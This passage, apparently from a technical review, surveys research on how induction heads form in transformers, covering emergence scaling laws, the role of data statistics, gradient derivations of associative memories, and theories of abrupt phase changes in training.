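The law predicts the general trend but misses some individual cases by a third or more. The reported correlation of 0.986 overstates its precision because it compares predicted and observed tokens, which both include the product of batch size and context size, and that product varies about 4,000-fold across the models. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

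The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and model size had no detectable effect. But all the models above 350 million parameters come from the Pythia family and share one batch size and one context size, so the exponents are untested in larger models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models learn in-context repetition faster from the same data. This conflicts with the finding that size had no effect, unless "faster" means a steeper rise rather than an earlier start. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models at one peak learning rate, so the constant may depend on the learning rate.

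The law predicts when induction heads will appear, but not whether they will. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16 tokens, it predicts that they appear after about 37,000 updates, or 9 million tokens. But models with that context length never developed induction heads, even after training on a billion tokens. The researchers had left such models out when they fitted the law.

The law may also fail for long contexts. In the table, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by 35%, but cut it by only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of searching through more tokens could eventually outweigh the benefit of more text per update. They note that Zucchet and colleagues found that emergence came later with longer contexts on a pure recall task.

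### Text generated from a hierarchy

Repeated pairs in natural text often have a hidden cause, such as a topic that runs through a document. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that such causes explain induction heads, the function vectors that carry information about a task, and the Hydra effect. The Hydra effect is the kind of compensation that backup heads provide in GPT-2 small.

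The first experiments used small transformers and artificial sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence had one of four global states, chosen at random, and consisted of 16 segments. Each segment had a local state that depended on the global one. The first six tokens of a segment gave evidence about its local state, the seventh was a marker, and the last was a query token that depended on both states. To predict the query token well, a model had to infer the global state from earlier segments.

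The control data had the same segments and vocabulary but no global state. Query tokens came from the average over the four states, so earlier segments were no help. The researchers trained ten pairs of models, each pair sharing a random seed, and tested for induction heads on separate random sequences.

Induction scores, function-vector scores and compensation for ablated heads were all much higher with hierarchical data, and these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Compensation for whole ablated layers differed only weakly, and that difference was not significant after the correction. The researchers also checked two conditions that their theory requires for the Hydra effect, one on the gradients of different heads and one on the geometry of the output. Both conditions also held in the control models, which showed no sign of the effect,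 so these conditions alone don't produce it.

The larger comparison used models with 17 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. One model learned from a grammar that built documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences. The other learned from an n-gram process, which picks each token using only the few tokens before it. The grammar model developed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, on a trajectory similar to OLMo-1B's on natural text. It also developed function vectors and the Hydra effect, while the n-gram model developed none of the three.

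### Could a third property be responsible?

Induction heads may appear wherever a statistic is high even if that statistic doesn't cause them. For example, web text with repeated pairs probably contains more names, lists and boilerplate than web text without them. Aoyama and colleagues selected natural passages because adding or removing pairs would have broken the syntax. Their selection ruled out batch size and context size as explanations, but not differences in content.

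Their generated text is better evidence because it has no topics or genres, and the researchers set the repetition themselves. The control isn't perfect, since more repetition still leaves fewer distinct tokens in a sequence. But of the two settings that swap the values 0.1 and 0.9, the one with a frequency of 0.9 has far fewer distinct tokens and did not produce induction heads. A narrow vocabulary within each sequence therefore isn't enough to produce them.

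Chan and colleagues also varied burstiness directly while keeping all characters equally common overall, so differences in overall frequency can't explain the result. But their bursty sequences changed frequency and reliability together, so the experiment can't establish which of the two mattered.

The hierarchical data are more open to the objection. Rohweder and colleagues describe their hierarchical and control data as sharing surface statistics, but datasets with the same overall averages can still differ in how often tokens repeat within a sequence. Suppose each of the four global states has a different query token that it produces 80% of the time. Two queries in a hierarchical sequence then have the same token at least 64% of the time. In the control data, each of these four tokens appears at 20% of queries, so two queries share one of them only 16% of the time. Since the same marker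 precedes every query, the hierarchical data contain more repeated pairs of marker and answer, and induction relies on such repeats.

The grammar and the n-gram process differ in burstiness and skew as well as hierarchy, although Rohweder and colleagues call hierarchy the only difference. The grammar reshuffles which words are common in each document, which makes words bursty. The n-gram process uses one fixed set of probabilities throughout, so a model can store everything useful in its weights. Word frequencies are also more skewed in the n-gram process, with a Zipf exponent of at least 1.2, compared with 1 in the grammar.

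They also conclude that hierarchy is necessary for induction heads. The sequences that Aoyama and colleagues generated count against this, because they had no grammar or topic and models trained on them still formed induction heads. One could reply that the pairs in the first half of a sequence act as its hidden state. "Hierarchy" would then mean anything that stays fixed within a sequence and changes between sequences, which includes repeated pairs.

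Two further controls would separate the explanations. One is an n-gram process that reshuffles its probabilities for each document, which would add burstiness without a grammar. The other is a grammar whose output matches the n-gram text in frequency and reliability. If induction heads formed on the reshuffled n-gram text but not on the matched grammar, repetition would be the better explanation. On natural text, researchers can instead trace a head to individual training examples, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* does, and retrain without them.

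## How the gradient writes data statistics into weights

The data affect the weights only through the gradient, so if repeated pairs in the text lead to induction heads, some part of the gradient must depend on those pairs. In small models, we can work out on paper what a step of gradient descent adds to each weight. The result is usually a simple statistic of the data, such as how often one token follows another.

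### One step in the simplest model

Take a model that predicts the next token from the current token alone. It has one weight $W_{xy}$ for every pair of tokens, and when the current token is $x$, the logit of $y$ is $W_{xy}$. Averaging the derivative of the loss for each logit over the data gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{xy}} = P(x)\,\big(\hat p(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of positions at which $x$ is the current token, $P(y \mid x)$ is how often $y$ follows it, and $\hat p(y \mid x)$ is the model's prediction. If all the weights start at zero, the model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. The first step therefore adds

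$$\Delta W_{xy} = \eta\,P(x)\left(P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{V}\right).$$

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, a quarter of all positions hold an a, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. In the data, the token after an a is b 70% of the time, and a, c and d 10% of the time each.

| Token after a | Frequency in the data | First prediction | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.45 = +0.1125 |
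| a, c or d | 0.10 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 × (−0.15) = −0.0375 each |

The matrix has begun to store the bigram table, which lists how often each token follows another. The prediction for b after a rises from 0.25 to about 0.28, so the next step adds less, about 0.105. The changes shrink to zero as the predictions approach the true frequencies. In the limit, the weight for b exceeds each of the other three by $\ln 7$, about 1.95, because b is seven times as likely as each of them.

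The factor $P(x)$ makes common tokens faster to learn. If the token a filled only 2.5% of positions and had the same successors, the first step would add 0.01125 for b, a tenth as much. With a large vocabulary, $1/V$ is close to zero and the change is nearly proportional to $P(x)P(y \mid x)$, the frequency of the pair, so common pairs enter the weights first. This holds for plain gradient descent, but the per-weight rescaling in most training runs should weaken the effect of frequency.

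### Storing pairs in a shared matrix

A language model doesn't have a separate weight for each pair of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 2.5 billion of them, whereas a matrix that maps 768-dimensional vectors to vectors of the same size has about 590,000 entries. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain how one matrix can still hold many pairs. Let $e_x$ be the embedding of token $x$, and let $u_y$ be the vector that the unembedding uses to compute the logit of $y$. The matrix is a weighted sum of outer products,

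$$W = \sum_{x,y} \alpha_{xy}\, u_y e_x^{\top}.$$

If the embeddings are orthonormal, each term $u_y e_x^{\top}$ maps $e_x$ to $u_y$ and any vector orthogonal to $e_x$ to zero. If the output vectors are also orthonormal, the score $u_y^{\top} W e_x$ is exactly $\alpha_{xy}$. A matrix of this form is an associative memory, which returns one item of a pair when given the other.

Token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other when there are more tokens than dimensions. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap between two of them of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions, or 0.04 for 768. Because of this overlap, each lookup returns the stored value plus some interference from other pairs.

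Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces such a memory if the embeddings and output vectors stay fixed. The first step from zero adds $\eta P(x)(P(y \mid x) - 1/V)$ to $\alpha_{xy}$, the same amount as in the model with one weight per pair. In the four-token example, the matrix gains $0.1125\,u_b e_a^{\top}$ and loses a third as much of $u_y e_a^{\top}$ for each other successor $y$ of $a$. Later steps change the coefficients but not the form of the matrix.

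In a transformer, the input to a matrix is usually a sum of several vectors, such as a token and its position, and only some of them help with the prediction. When the possible answers are equally common, the first step from zero produces

$$W = \frac{\eta}{V}\sum_{k} u_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^{\top},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average input overall. Anything that is the same on average for every answer cancels. For example, suppose the input is the answer's own embedding plus a random position. The average position is the same whatever the answer, so the matrix stores only the link from each token to itself. Averaging over enough data can thus pick out a useful component even when every single input is mostly noise.

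### The order in which the induction circuit forms

To follow an induction circuit as it forms, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters followed a fixed bigram table estimated from Shakespeare. But in each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same successor, chosen at random for that sequence. A model can learn the fixed table in its weights, but it has to read a trigger's successor from the context. After a successor's first appearance, a standard two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

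They then simplified the model until each matrix had one function. The embeddings and several attention matrices keep their random starting values, and training changes only four matrices. The table lists these four in roughly the order the model learned them.

| Matrix | Pairs it needs to store | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | each token and its usual successors | predicts from the bigram table |
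| Second-layer output | each attended token and its own logit | copies the attended token |
| Second-layer keys | each trigger and the copy of it that the first head writes | finds the position after the trigger |
| First-layer keys | each position and the one before it | attends to the previous token |

The induction circuit consists of the last three, and the model learned them from the output backwards. The chain rule explains why. Let $a_t$ be the attention that a head pays to position $t$, and let $b_t$ be the benefit of reading from that position, meaning how far the head's output from there pushes the logits toward the correct answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to the attention score for position $t$ is

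$$-a_t\Big(b_t - \sum_j a_j b_j\Big).$$

Gradient descent raises a position's attention score if reading from that position is better than the head's current average. With a random output matrix, the benefit of reading from a position is unrelated to whether it holds the right answer, so the gradients from different sequences mostly cancel and don't shift the head's attention in a consistent direction.

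The output matrix can learn without help from the attention scores. At the start, attention is nearly uniform, so the second head outputs an average of the whole context. When a trigger recurs, its successor is already in the context, while any other token is there only by chance. The average therefore contains slightly more of the correct answer than of other tokens. In a simplified setting with one trigger per sequence of length $n$, Bietti and colleagues calculate that one gradient step links each token to its own logit with a strength of about $\eta/(Vn)$. If the input contained the answer alone, the strength would be $\eta/V$, which is 256 times as large for these sequences. The current token isn't averaged with others, which helps explain why the model learns the bigram table sooner. After this step the predictions remain close to random, because the average doesn't identify which of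 its tokens is the answer.

Once the output matrix has learned to copy the attended token, attending to the trigger's successor raises the correct logit, so the gradient on the second-layer keys favours that position. The first head still attends uniformly, so it writes an average of the tokens so far at each position. Suppose the successor first appears at position 128 of 256. The trigger, one position earlier, makes up 1/128 (0.8%) of the average written there, compared with a mean of about 0.3% across all positions. This small excess is enough for the gradient to link the trigger to the copy of it that the first head writes. The gradient can then improve the first-layer keys, because the match becomes stronger if the first head attends only to the previous token.

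The proof takes one step on each matrix in this order, so it shows that the order works, but not that training would follow it. Evidence that training does follow it comes from experiments in which Bietti and colleagues froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned to copy. The output matrix learned the right pairs on its own, although accuracy stayed low. The second-layer keys were easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first-layer keys were with the second layer frozen. Training both together still seemed to help, so the stages aren't cleanly separated.

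Learning was also slower when triggers were few, rare, or changed from one sequence to the next. The researchers suggest that few or rare triggers give the output matrix too few examples to learn from, while changing triggers give the second-layer keys more tokens to store. The slower learning with rare triggers is the closest these experiments come to testing the prediction that common pairs are learned first.

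When every sequence used the same triggers, the second head attended only to the tokens that followed those triggers and did not respond to other repeated tokens. The matching matrix had stored each trigger separately. A general rule for matching equal tokens appeared only when any token could be a trigger. The full memory is a sum that matches every token with itself, which would produce the positive eigenvalues that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model.

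The bigram memory and the induction head both add to the logits, and they can raise the logits of different tokens. Wang and Sato analysed a two-layer model with weights built as associative memories. If two different tokens have followed the current token earlier in the context, the model outputs one of those two or the most likely other successor in the fixed bigram table. The choice depends on the table's probabilities and on how often each pair occurs in the context.

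### How attention learns where to look

In Bietti and colleagues' data, the successor always comes right after the trigger. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) ask how attention could learn which earlier position matters. In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the current token. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change from one sequence to the next. If each position's parent is the one just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain with a new transition table, which the model has to estimate from the context.

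The first layer has one score for each pair of positions, all starting at zero. The second layer starts with a weak tendency to attend to positions where the first layer has copied a token equal to the last one. Consider what happens if position $i$ attends slightly more to position $j$. When the token at $j$ equals the last token in the sequence, the second layer reads from $i$ a little more. This improves the prediction if the token at $i$ is a likely successor of the token at $j$. The gradient therefore measures how closely the tokens at $j$ and $i$ resemble a token and its successor. Apart from a constant factor and an error that shrinks for long sequences, the signal is

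$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\right] - 1,$$

where $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows $s$ in the current sequence, $\mu(s')$ is how common $s'$ is there, and the expectation is over transition tables.

If $j$ is the parent of $i$, this equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens,

$$I = \sum_{s,s'} \frac{P(s,s')^2}{P(s)\,P(s')} - 1,$$

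averaged over the transition tables. It is a measure of dependence, and it is zero if knowing one token says nothing about the other.

The parent has the strongest signal because of the data-processing inequality from information theory. If A affects C only through B, then A can't carry more information about C than B does. In a Markov chain, for example, a token two positions back affects the current one only through the token in between. Nichani and colleagues prove that the signal from any other earlier position $j$ is at most the average of the parent's mutual information with the token at $i$ and $j$'s mutual information with that same token. By the inequality, $j$'s mutual information is smaller than the parent's, so the average is smaller than the parent's signal.

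A chain with two tokens makes the numbers easy to check. The current token repeats with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the other half, so those in the second half mostly alternate between the two tokens.

| Position that $i$ attends to | Mutual information with the token at $i$ | Signal in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| itself | 1.00 | 0 |
| one back (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
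| two back | 0.41 | 0 |
| three back | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The signal equals the mutual information only at the parent. Tokens two positions apart tend to be equal in both kinds of sequence. Equality matches the usual relation between a token and its successor in the first kind and is the opposite of that relation in the second, so the two contributions cancel. Three positions back, the contributions don't cancel, but the signal is still weaker than at the parent.

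The inequality doesn't cover the current position itself. The signal there is zero only because the theorem assumes that repetition and alternation balance out across sequences. If repetition were more likely than alternation in every sequence, the formula would give the current position a signal of 0.8, more than the parent's 0.64. The first head would then start by attending to the current token instead of the previous one. This makes sense because in data full of immediate repeats, finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting that same token is a good first guess.

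When the assumptions hold, the parent's score rises fastest, and Nichani and colleagues prove that it remains the highest until nearly all the attention goes to the parent. Positions without a parent get almost no signal and continue to attend uniformly. In effect, the gradient carries out a known method for recovering a tree of dependencies by linking each item to the earlier one that shares the most information with it.

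Training then strengthens the match between equal tokens in the second layer. In "A B … A C … A", the second-layer head learns to attend to B and C and average them, so its output estimates how often each token follows A. On a Markov chain, the trained first layer is a previous-token head and the second is an induction head. The loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sequences get longer, and the model also works on transition tables unlike those in training.

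#### What the proof takes for granted

For their proof, Nichani and colleagues impose the two stages by training the first layer with the second frozen, then the reverse. The model contains only the blocks of weights that the solution needs, its output already copies the attended token, and the second layer starts with a weak version of the right match. Training uses the exact average gradient over all possible sequences, and the sequence length is much larger than the vocabulary size. In less restrictive experiments, two-layer models had to learn all of their attention blocks and an output matrix. For several different patterns of parents, they ended up with large weights only in the blocks that the proof keeps.

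Nichani and colleagues' proof trains the first layer before the second, while Bietti and colleagues found that the later parts of the network form first. The different starting points explain most of this difference. In the proof, the first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of the initial match in the second layer. Without that match, and without an output that copies, the first layer would receive no training signal. Both papers therefore support the conclusion that a previous-token head can form only once something later in the network can use what it writes.

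According to Nichani and colleagues, the earlier theory requires a vocabulary much larger than the context, and theirs requires the reverse. GPT-2 is closer to the earlier theory's condition, since its vocabulary is about 50 times as large as its context.

### How symmetry in the data limits what training can change

The proof also assumes that swapping the names of tokens leaves the data's statistics unchanged. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives far more from such symmetries and lets all the trainable parts of the model learn at once.

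Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, where a and b are partners that often occur together, as are c and d. If the data treat both pairs alike, and treat the two members of each pair alike, the average gradient can't distinguish between them either. The gradient for a matrix that compares tokens then has the following pattern:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | p | q | r | r |
| b | q | p | r | r |
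| c | r | r | p | q |
| d | r | r | q | p |

The matrix's sixteen entries have only three distinct values: one for a token and itself, one for a token and its partner, and one for unrelated tokens. If the embeddings average to zero, the part common to all entries has no effect, so two numbers describe the matrix. This remains true when more pairs are added. Matrices with this pattern form a subspace, and weights that start in it stay there during gradient descent because every step adds a matrix with the same pattern.

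Positions have a similar symmetry. The model reads a list of pairs followed by a single token, such as "a b, g h, c d, g", and has to produce h. Each pair has a random offset, as if unrelated text of unknown length came between them. A head can then use only two positional relations, the same position and the previous position. Together with the two relations between tokens, this gives four elementary operations for an attention head that reads the original input.

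For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the subspace has 28 coordinates. Four belong to the first layer. The second layer can build its query from either the original input or the first head's output, and the same goes for its key, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The output matrix can apply either of the two token relations to any of four sources of information, which adds 8. Only four of the 28 coordinates grew appreciably in training:

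| Coordinate | Part of the model | Effect as it grows |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | first-layer attention | attends to the previous position |
| $\beta$ | second-layer attention | matches the current token with the token that the first head copied |
| $\gamma$ | output | predicts the token that the second head retrieved |
| $\delta$ | output | predicts the current token's usual partner from memory |

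The first three make up the induction circuit. The fourth is the bigram table again, reduced to a single number because all the pairs are equally strong. It grew first, and another theorem in the paper describes how it competes with the other three.

Musat and colleagues tested these roles by keeping only chosen coordinates of a trained model and removing the rest. They measured in-context learning on rare tokens, whose embeddings changed with every sequence so that the model couldn't memorise them. For in-weights learning, they used common tokens and left the partner out of the context.

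| Coordinates kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| any two of $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ | 0.05 or less | 0.06 or less |

Removing any one of the three coordinates destroys in-context learning. The 0.99 for $\delta$ alone shows that this coordinate points to the right partner, but not that its effect is large, because even a small effect determines the answer when nothing else affects the logits. In the whole model, the induction circuit probably outweighs $\delta$ by promoting tokens from the context. About 90% of the tokens in this run were rare, so the model gained little from memorising pairs.

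#### Training with four numbers

To test whether the other weights had mattered during training, Musat and colleagues trained the model again and set everything except the four coordinates to zero after every step. The two abilities still emerged in much the same way as in the unconstrained model. The evidence comes from one small model with an 80-token vocabulary, trained for 250 steps with a single random seed.

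The theorem covers only weights that start inside the subspace, which random weights almost never do. The researchers observed that the weights became more closely aligned with the subspace during training, but they didn't prove that training draws them toward it. The proof also doesn't cover the noise in real gradients. It uses an average over all possible data, in which the symmetries are exact, while a batch of a few hundred sequences will contain some pairs more often than others.

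Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn a harder task, depth-first search, which explores a network of nodes and backtracks at dead ends. The node names are interchangeable in their training data, and training again stays within a low-dimensional structure.

### From small models to language models

Natural language has almost none of this symmetry. Swapping "Barack" and "the" throughout a corpus would change its statistics. Musat and colleagues extend their method to less regular data, but the number of coordinates grows as tokens become less interchangeable. Giving each pair a fixed order, so that one token is always first, raises the number of token relations from two to five. If no two tokens are interchangeable, every entry of the table can have its own value, which means 2.5 billion values for GPT-2's vocabulary,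 and the theorem no longer rules anything out. An approximate version of the theorem might still hold if large groups of words behave alike, but that would need its own proof.

The derivations for induction also keep the embeddings fixed. In a language model, embeddings change during training, and words with related meanings come to have similar vectors. Storing one pair then partly stores similar pairs, because the memory responds to any vector that overlaps with $e_x$. This could help explain why some induction heads match related words instead of identical ones, but the calculations above can't confirm it.

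Linear memories also can't store an answer that depends on a combination of inputs, because a matrix given the sum of two vectors returns the sum of what it would return for each. The same limit makes a one-layer model raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". Non-linear feed-forward layers can overcome it. Musat and colleagues argue that their subspace extends to such layers and to normalisation if those weights start with a matching structure. They only sketch a proof for trainable value matrices.

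Most transformers have many heads per layer, and these heads all receive similar gradients at first. When Nichani and colleagues trained models on a task where each token had several parents, different heads learned to attend to different parents. They couldn't explain how identical heads come to divide the work and left this as an open problem. The answer matters for predicting which head in a language model will become the induction head.

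The evidence that the results carry over is mostly indirect. Bietti and colleagues report similar observations in models with trained embeddings, normalisation and non-linear layers, though still on their synthetic data. The derivations also predict the direction of the first steps better than how long the whole process takes. A one-step calculation can't explain why the loss often plateaus before an induction circuit grows quickly.

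## Why circuits with several parts appear suddenly

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. The final value was similar in small and large models. Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

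*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* calls this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it too. Its effects on individual predictions look like those of induction. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

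The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues note that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would allow other mechanisms to form. They had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so the timing could more easily be a coincidence there. Two interventions strengthen the case for small models. Mixing each key with the previous one, which makes induction easier to build, made the jump happen earlier in models with two or more layers. Ablating the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

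### Two parts that scale each other's gradient

A plateau followed by a fast rise doesn't require anything sudden in the data or the training procedure. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output depends only on their product $u = ab$. The data reward a product of $s$, the strength of the structure to be learned, and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. Gradient descent with small steps then gives

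$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-u),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each part's gradient is multiplied by the other part. While $b$ is close to zero, changing $a$ hardly affects the output, so $a$ receives almost no push, and the same holds the other way round. By the product rule, $u$ grows at the rate $(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If the two parts start equal they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2 = 2u$ and

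$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from $u_0$, it reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

With $u_0 = 0.0001$, this is $\tfrac12\ln 9{,}999 \approx 4.6$ for $s = 1$ and $\ln 4{,}999 \approx 8.5$ for $s = 0.5$.

| Time | $u$ when $s = 1$ | $u$ when $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0007 |
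| 4 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The model has nearly finished learning the stronger structure before the weaker one becomes visible. If a single weight $w$ replaced the product, the equation would be $dw/dt = s - w$. Growth would then be fastest at the start, and every structure would reach half its final height at $t = 0.69$, whatever its strength.

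During the plateau, the product grows a lot but the loss barely changes. For $s = 1$, at time 2.3, half the time needed to reach half height, the product has grown about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the loss has fallen by only 2%.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived this equation in *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2014). A deep linear network is a stack of matrices with no non-linear step between them, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. It still learns non-linearly because the matrices multiply each other. Under suitable starting conditions, the network learns each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs independently, along its own S-shaped curve.

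A third part makes the wait much longer. If the output is $abc$ and the three parts stay equal, each grows at the rate $a^2(s-a^3)$. With $s = 1$ and every part starting at 0.01, the output takes 4.6 units of time to reach half its final value with two parts, and about 99 with three. The induction circuit has at least three learned parts: previous-token attention, matching and copying. But its weights don't all start near zero, and some parts can begin learning without the others, so this example only illustrates how the delay arises.

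### The same interaction in transformers

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) attributes the sudden appearance of induction heads to nested non-linearities. In an induction circuit, the first head's softmax determines what the second head's keys contain, the second head's softmax determines what the circuit copies, and a final softmax turns the result into a prediction. Reddy modelled this chain as three nested logits learned in sequence, and the model reproduced the sudden appearance.

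A more direct test is to supply one part of the circuit and watch how the rest learns. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (Singh et al., 2024) did this by clamping activations, which means holding them at chosen values throughout training. It identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the phase change. In the two-part model, holding $b$ at 1 turns the equation for $a$ into $da/dt = s - a$, and the plateau disappears. If the plateau came from something unrelated to the interaction, such as a slow start to training as a whole, supplying one part would not remove it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, described below, applies the same logic by supplying attention patterns.

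Parts that are useful on their own can produce several smaller steps. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains of a few symbols and kept changing the transition probabilities, so that the models had to estimate them from the context. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the predictions passed through three stages. For the sequence "A B B A B A B B A", they would be:

| Stage | Basis of the prediction | Probability of B next |
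|---|---|---|
| Uniform | no information from the context | 1/2 |
| Unigram | how often each symbol has occurred | 5/9 |
| Bigram | what has followed A so far | 3/3 |

The unigram stage needs only uniform attention and an output that copies, which Bietti and colleagues found a model can begin to learn first. The bigram stage comes later because it also needs the previous-token head and the matching step. The model therefore gets some benefit from an unfinished induction circuit on this data, and how sudden the last step looks depends on the size of that benefit.

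### Finding the right position

Softmax attention can cause a plateau even when the output matrix already works. Suppose only one earlier position is useful, and reading from it brings a benefit of 1. If the head gives that position an attention weight of $\alpha$, the gradient pushes that position's score up in proportion to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. A head that initially spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions has $\alpha = 0.001$, so the push is very weak at first and strengthens as the head attends more to the right position.

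Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning in *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, where "sparse" means that attention concentrates on a few positions. Using a theory of a simplified model and experiments on small transformers, they found that the time a sparse pattern takes to emerge follows power laws in properties of the task. Repetition in the data could make it emerge much sooner.

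In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. They recorded the first checkpoint at which the right token became the model's top prediction for a given prompt. One prompt consisted of the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue it with 9, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and the timing varied between seeds within each size.

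They then took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the one before. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the lost probability. Two of these heads had gone from nearly uniform attention to recognisable previous-token and copying patterns between the two checkpoints. Since the experiment changed only the attention patterns, the rest of what the task needs, such as output matrices that copy, must have been largely in place before the ability appeared. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery may be inflated.

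Baherwani and colleagues used synthetic tasks, for which they knew the correct attention pattern and could supply it during training. In one, the model read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three of the first set. The loss fell in steps, one for each output bit the model learned. When they added a bias toward the right positions to every attention head, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another task, longer sequences lengthened the plateau until the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with the bias the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any length. The useful positions in these tasks are fixed in advance, whereas an induction head has to find its position from the content of the text. The researchers caution that patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

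### A jump in the best solution

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain the suddenness with a Bayesian analysis of which attention pattern is most probable given $P$ training sequences. They do not follow a model through training. Their network has one layer and one head, and it must output the token before each position, as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit.

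In this analysis, an attention pattern's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how readily the weights produce it before training. Uniform attention is easier to produce, but attention to the previous token fits better, and this advantage in fit grows with the number of training sequences, $P$. For softmax attention, both patterns are local optima. At about 300 sequences in the main example, the previous-token pattern becomes more probable than the uniform one, so the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other without passing through anything in between. This is called a first-order phase transition.

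Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, instead starts to average over the whole context once it has enough data, and with more data it gradually shifts toward the previous token. Networks trained in the usual way followed the predicted curves for both kinds of attention. The task and the rest of the network were the same, so the comparison shows that softmax contributes to the jump.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that, with softmax, no signal precedes the onset of copying, which is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it plots results against the amount of data given to separately trained networks, not against the number of steps one network has taken. The best solution can change abruptly between 290 and 310 sequences even if every network trained on 310 reaches it by slow, measurable growth. The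 analysis also uses random tokens, supplies the right answers as labels, and leaves out the second layer that makes previous-token attention useful in a language model.

### All the parts at once

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that chance plays a larger role. In this account, a partly built circuit brings no benefit, so gradient descent can't improve it step by step. The circuit forms when random fluctuations in training happen to align all the missing parts at once. If each part had a one-in-ten chance of being aligned in a given attempt, two missing parts would align about once in 100 attempts and three about once in 1,000. With $K$ missing parts, the circuit forms at a rate proportional to $e^{-\beta K}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that each missing part lowers the rate more.

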